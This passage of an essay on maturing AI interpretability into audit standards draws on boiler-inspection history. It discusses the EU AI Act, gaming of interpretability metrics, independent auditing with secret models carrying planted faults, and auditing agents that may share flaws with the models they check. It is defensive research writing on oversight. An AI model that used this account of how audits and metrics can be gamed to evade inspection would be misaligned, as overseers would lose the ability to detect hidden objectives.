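| Design instrumentalities | A team that learned from textbooks and courses designs a new tool that meets someone else's requirement | Another new tool from the group that invented the last one |
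| Methods | Non-specialists follow written instructions and reach an expert's finding without having seen it | Experts running their own code again |

The release milestone would be the most convincing because a delay costs the developer money, as a boiler inspector's refusal cost the boiler's owner. It would also be easy to observe if the developer had published the threshold first. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the test had changed the decision or merely supported one the developer had already made.

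One partial success is 2025 work on training robots by Christopher Agia and others, which Orgad and colleagues describe. Agia's team used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected a model, to find demonstrations that were making a robot worse. They then matched the best existing results with a third of the original data. The analysis changed a practical decision, but the same researchers did both the analysis and the deciding.

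Testing the methods milestone would take little more than volunteers. Suppose 20 software engineers take a two-day course and then look for a fault that an expert has already found in a model. Ten of them get the interpretability tool and its instructions, and ten can only converse with the model. If eight succeed with the tool and four without it, there is about an 8 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. Forty engineers would give stronger evidence, because at the same success rates the figure falls to about 1 per cent. One research group could run this trial in a few weeks, and it would show directly whether the tool lets non-experts do what an expert can do.

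### What the law asks for

European legislators have acted before the field has reached these milestones. The EU's AI Act classes some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. As Mahale explains, companies that provide such systems must document "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess what technical measures people need to interpret its outputs. The Act also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played.

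According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 gives companies more time to meet their duties for high-risk systems. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

The quoted wording doesn't require anyone to look inside a model, although Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for these documents. A company could probably describe a system's general logic by explaining what data it learned from, what information it receives and how staff use its answers. The wording also gives officials no threshold to check, unlike the limit of 25 pounds per square inch. Mahale's acceptance criterion would provide one by requiring most defensible analyses to agree on a claim,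 but no regulator has to use it.

Formal standards on explainability are similarly general. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed four principles: an AI system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should reflect how the system really works, and the system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for. In 2025 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TS 6254, a technical specification on approaches to explaining machine-learning systems. ISO uses this type of document mainly for subjects that are still developing. Neither the principles nor the specification sets a score that an explanation must reach.

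Amodei opposes requiring companies to scan their models at this stage, because it isn't clear what a law should require. He would instead make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic would have to obey any such mandate. But the boiler rules support his argument, because Massachusetts could regulate pressure once every boiler could have a gauge, and regulators have no agreed way to measure deception in a model.

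If several companies published what they looked for, which tools they used and how often those tools failed in trials, regulators could compare the results and choose a threshold that some of the companies already met.

Law can also create a market for interpretability. Amodei points out that lenders can't use opaque models for some mortgage decisions, because the law requires them to explain those decisions. He expects Anthropic to sell interpretability to such industries. In Shaw's history of engineering, customers with practical problems did much to advance crafts. But a tool that gives lenders explanations that satisfy a court may be no better at finding a model's hidden objective.

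### The case against early standards

Customers and governments have often imposed software techniques before anyone knew whether they worked. The US Department of Defense made Ada its standard programming language because the benefits seemed too obvious to need careful testing. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods, which use mathematics to specify and check programs, for safety-critical systems. Pfleeger notes that the ministry had little evidence of their benefits, and that software engineers didn't even agree on what counted as a formal method. Other organisations trained staff in methods nobody went on to use, or bought tools that soon disappeared from the market.

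Interpretability standards could also target the wrong settings. Mahale examined which settings determine how large a circuit an analyst finds. The replacement values for switched-off parts of the model, combined with the choice of altered prompts, accounted for 78.8 per cent of the variation in circuit size, and the evaluation metric for only 0.7 per cent. A committee that saw these figures would naturally standardise the replacement values and ignore the metric. However, the metric matters most for how often analysts' claims conflict, and standardising the replacement values barely reduces those conflicts.

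The boiler code shows how a standard can allow methods to change. ASME has kept revising it, and by 2001 it had grown from 114 pages to more than 16,000. ASME explains that it also publishes "code cases", which let manufacturers use materials and methods that the existing rules don't cover. A standard for interpretability could similarly specify a detection rate and let auditors choose the tool.

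Publishing a score also encourages companies to optimize for it. Mahale's study includes 3,960 analyses for each of four metrics. Only 13 analyses failed to produce an acceptable circuit under comprehensiveness, which measures how much performance drops when the analyst removes the circuit. Under sufficiency, which tests the circuit on its own, 3,083 failed. A company that could choose its own metric would therefore pass almost every time by choosing comprehensiveness. Mahale also cites work by Hsia and others, who raised scores on both measures without changing the model's predictions or the explanations.

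Boiler inspectors reduced this kind of problem by separating the maker from the examiner. From 1935 the National Board had a university laboratory measure how much steam safety valves could release. For interpretability, an independent body could hold a secret collection of models with planted faults, give auditors a few at a time and retire each model after use, so that auditors couldn't tune their tools to the faults in advance. The body would need a steady supply of new faults, though, and would have to keep details of the old ones out of the training data for AI auditors.

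The speed of AI development may be the hardest problem for anyone writing a handbook. Engineers used Durand and Lesley's propeller data for many years, but if a team needs four months to build a table for a model that its developer replaces after six, the table is current for only two. Software engineers had the same problem with products that changed much more slowly. Shaw judged the publication cycle of handbooks too slow for software, and its standards relatively weak.

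Programmers put much of their codified knowledge into tools, reusable frameworks, catalogues of design patterns and question-and-answer websites. Shaw found that they still lacked good guidance on choosing between designs. Interpretability likewise has widely used software libraries but little advice on which tool suits which model.

A table could also take the form of software. A team could write the tests once, run them on each new model and publish the new figures with the old ones. If a probe's error rate stayed within a narrow band over five generations of models, engineers would have some reason to trust it on the sixth. If the error rate jumped, they would know that the old figures no longer applied. The team would need access to each model's internals soon after release, preferably before.

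### Could AI agents shorten the timetable?

Amodei wrote in 2025 that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Software techniques took an average of 17 years to mature, according to Redwine and Riddle, so his plan makes sense only if interpretability can mature several times as fast. AI agents that do research are the most likely way to achieve that.

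*AuditBench* provides some evidence from 2026 that agents could help. Its agent completed 5,376 investigations with the six options compared earlier, whereas the Air Force had to take its cracked parts to inspectors at 20 sites. Repeated testing used to take up much of an engineer's time, but now it takes little. Agents could also rerun a table for every new model, or try thousands of combinations of settings that a human analyst would never get through.

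Repeating trials more often doesn't remove every bottleneck, because trials also need new kinds of fault. Agents may be able to invent and plant these quickly, but they can't tell whether planted faults resemble natural ones without a record of problems found in real use.

Agents would also change how long people take to adopt a technique. Redwine and Riddle found that a technique took 7.5 years on average to become widely available after its developers finished it. People had to hear about it, see it work elsewhere and learn to use it. An agent can start using a new tool as soon as someone connects it, but it may use it badly, as the agent in *AuditBench* often did. Repeating that test with one of the more capable agents of late 2026 would show how much of this weakness remains.

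The agents that audit models also need to be checked. Barez and colleagues discuss governance concerns and guardrails for automated interpretability, and advise combining automated and human analysis. An auditing agent is an inspection tool, so, like a probe, it needs measured rates of detection and false alarms. If the agent and the model come from the same developer, they may also have acquired the same flaws from similar training data. Researchers could test for this by planting faults in a model and comparing which ones agents from several developers miss.
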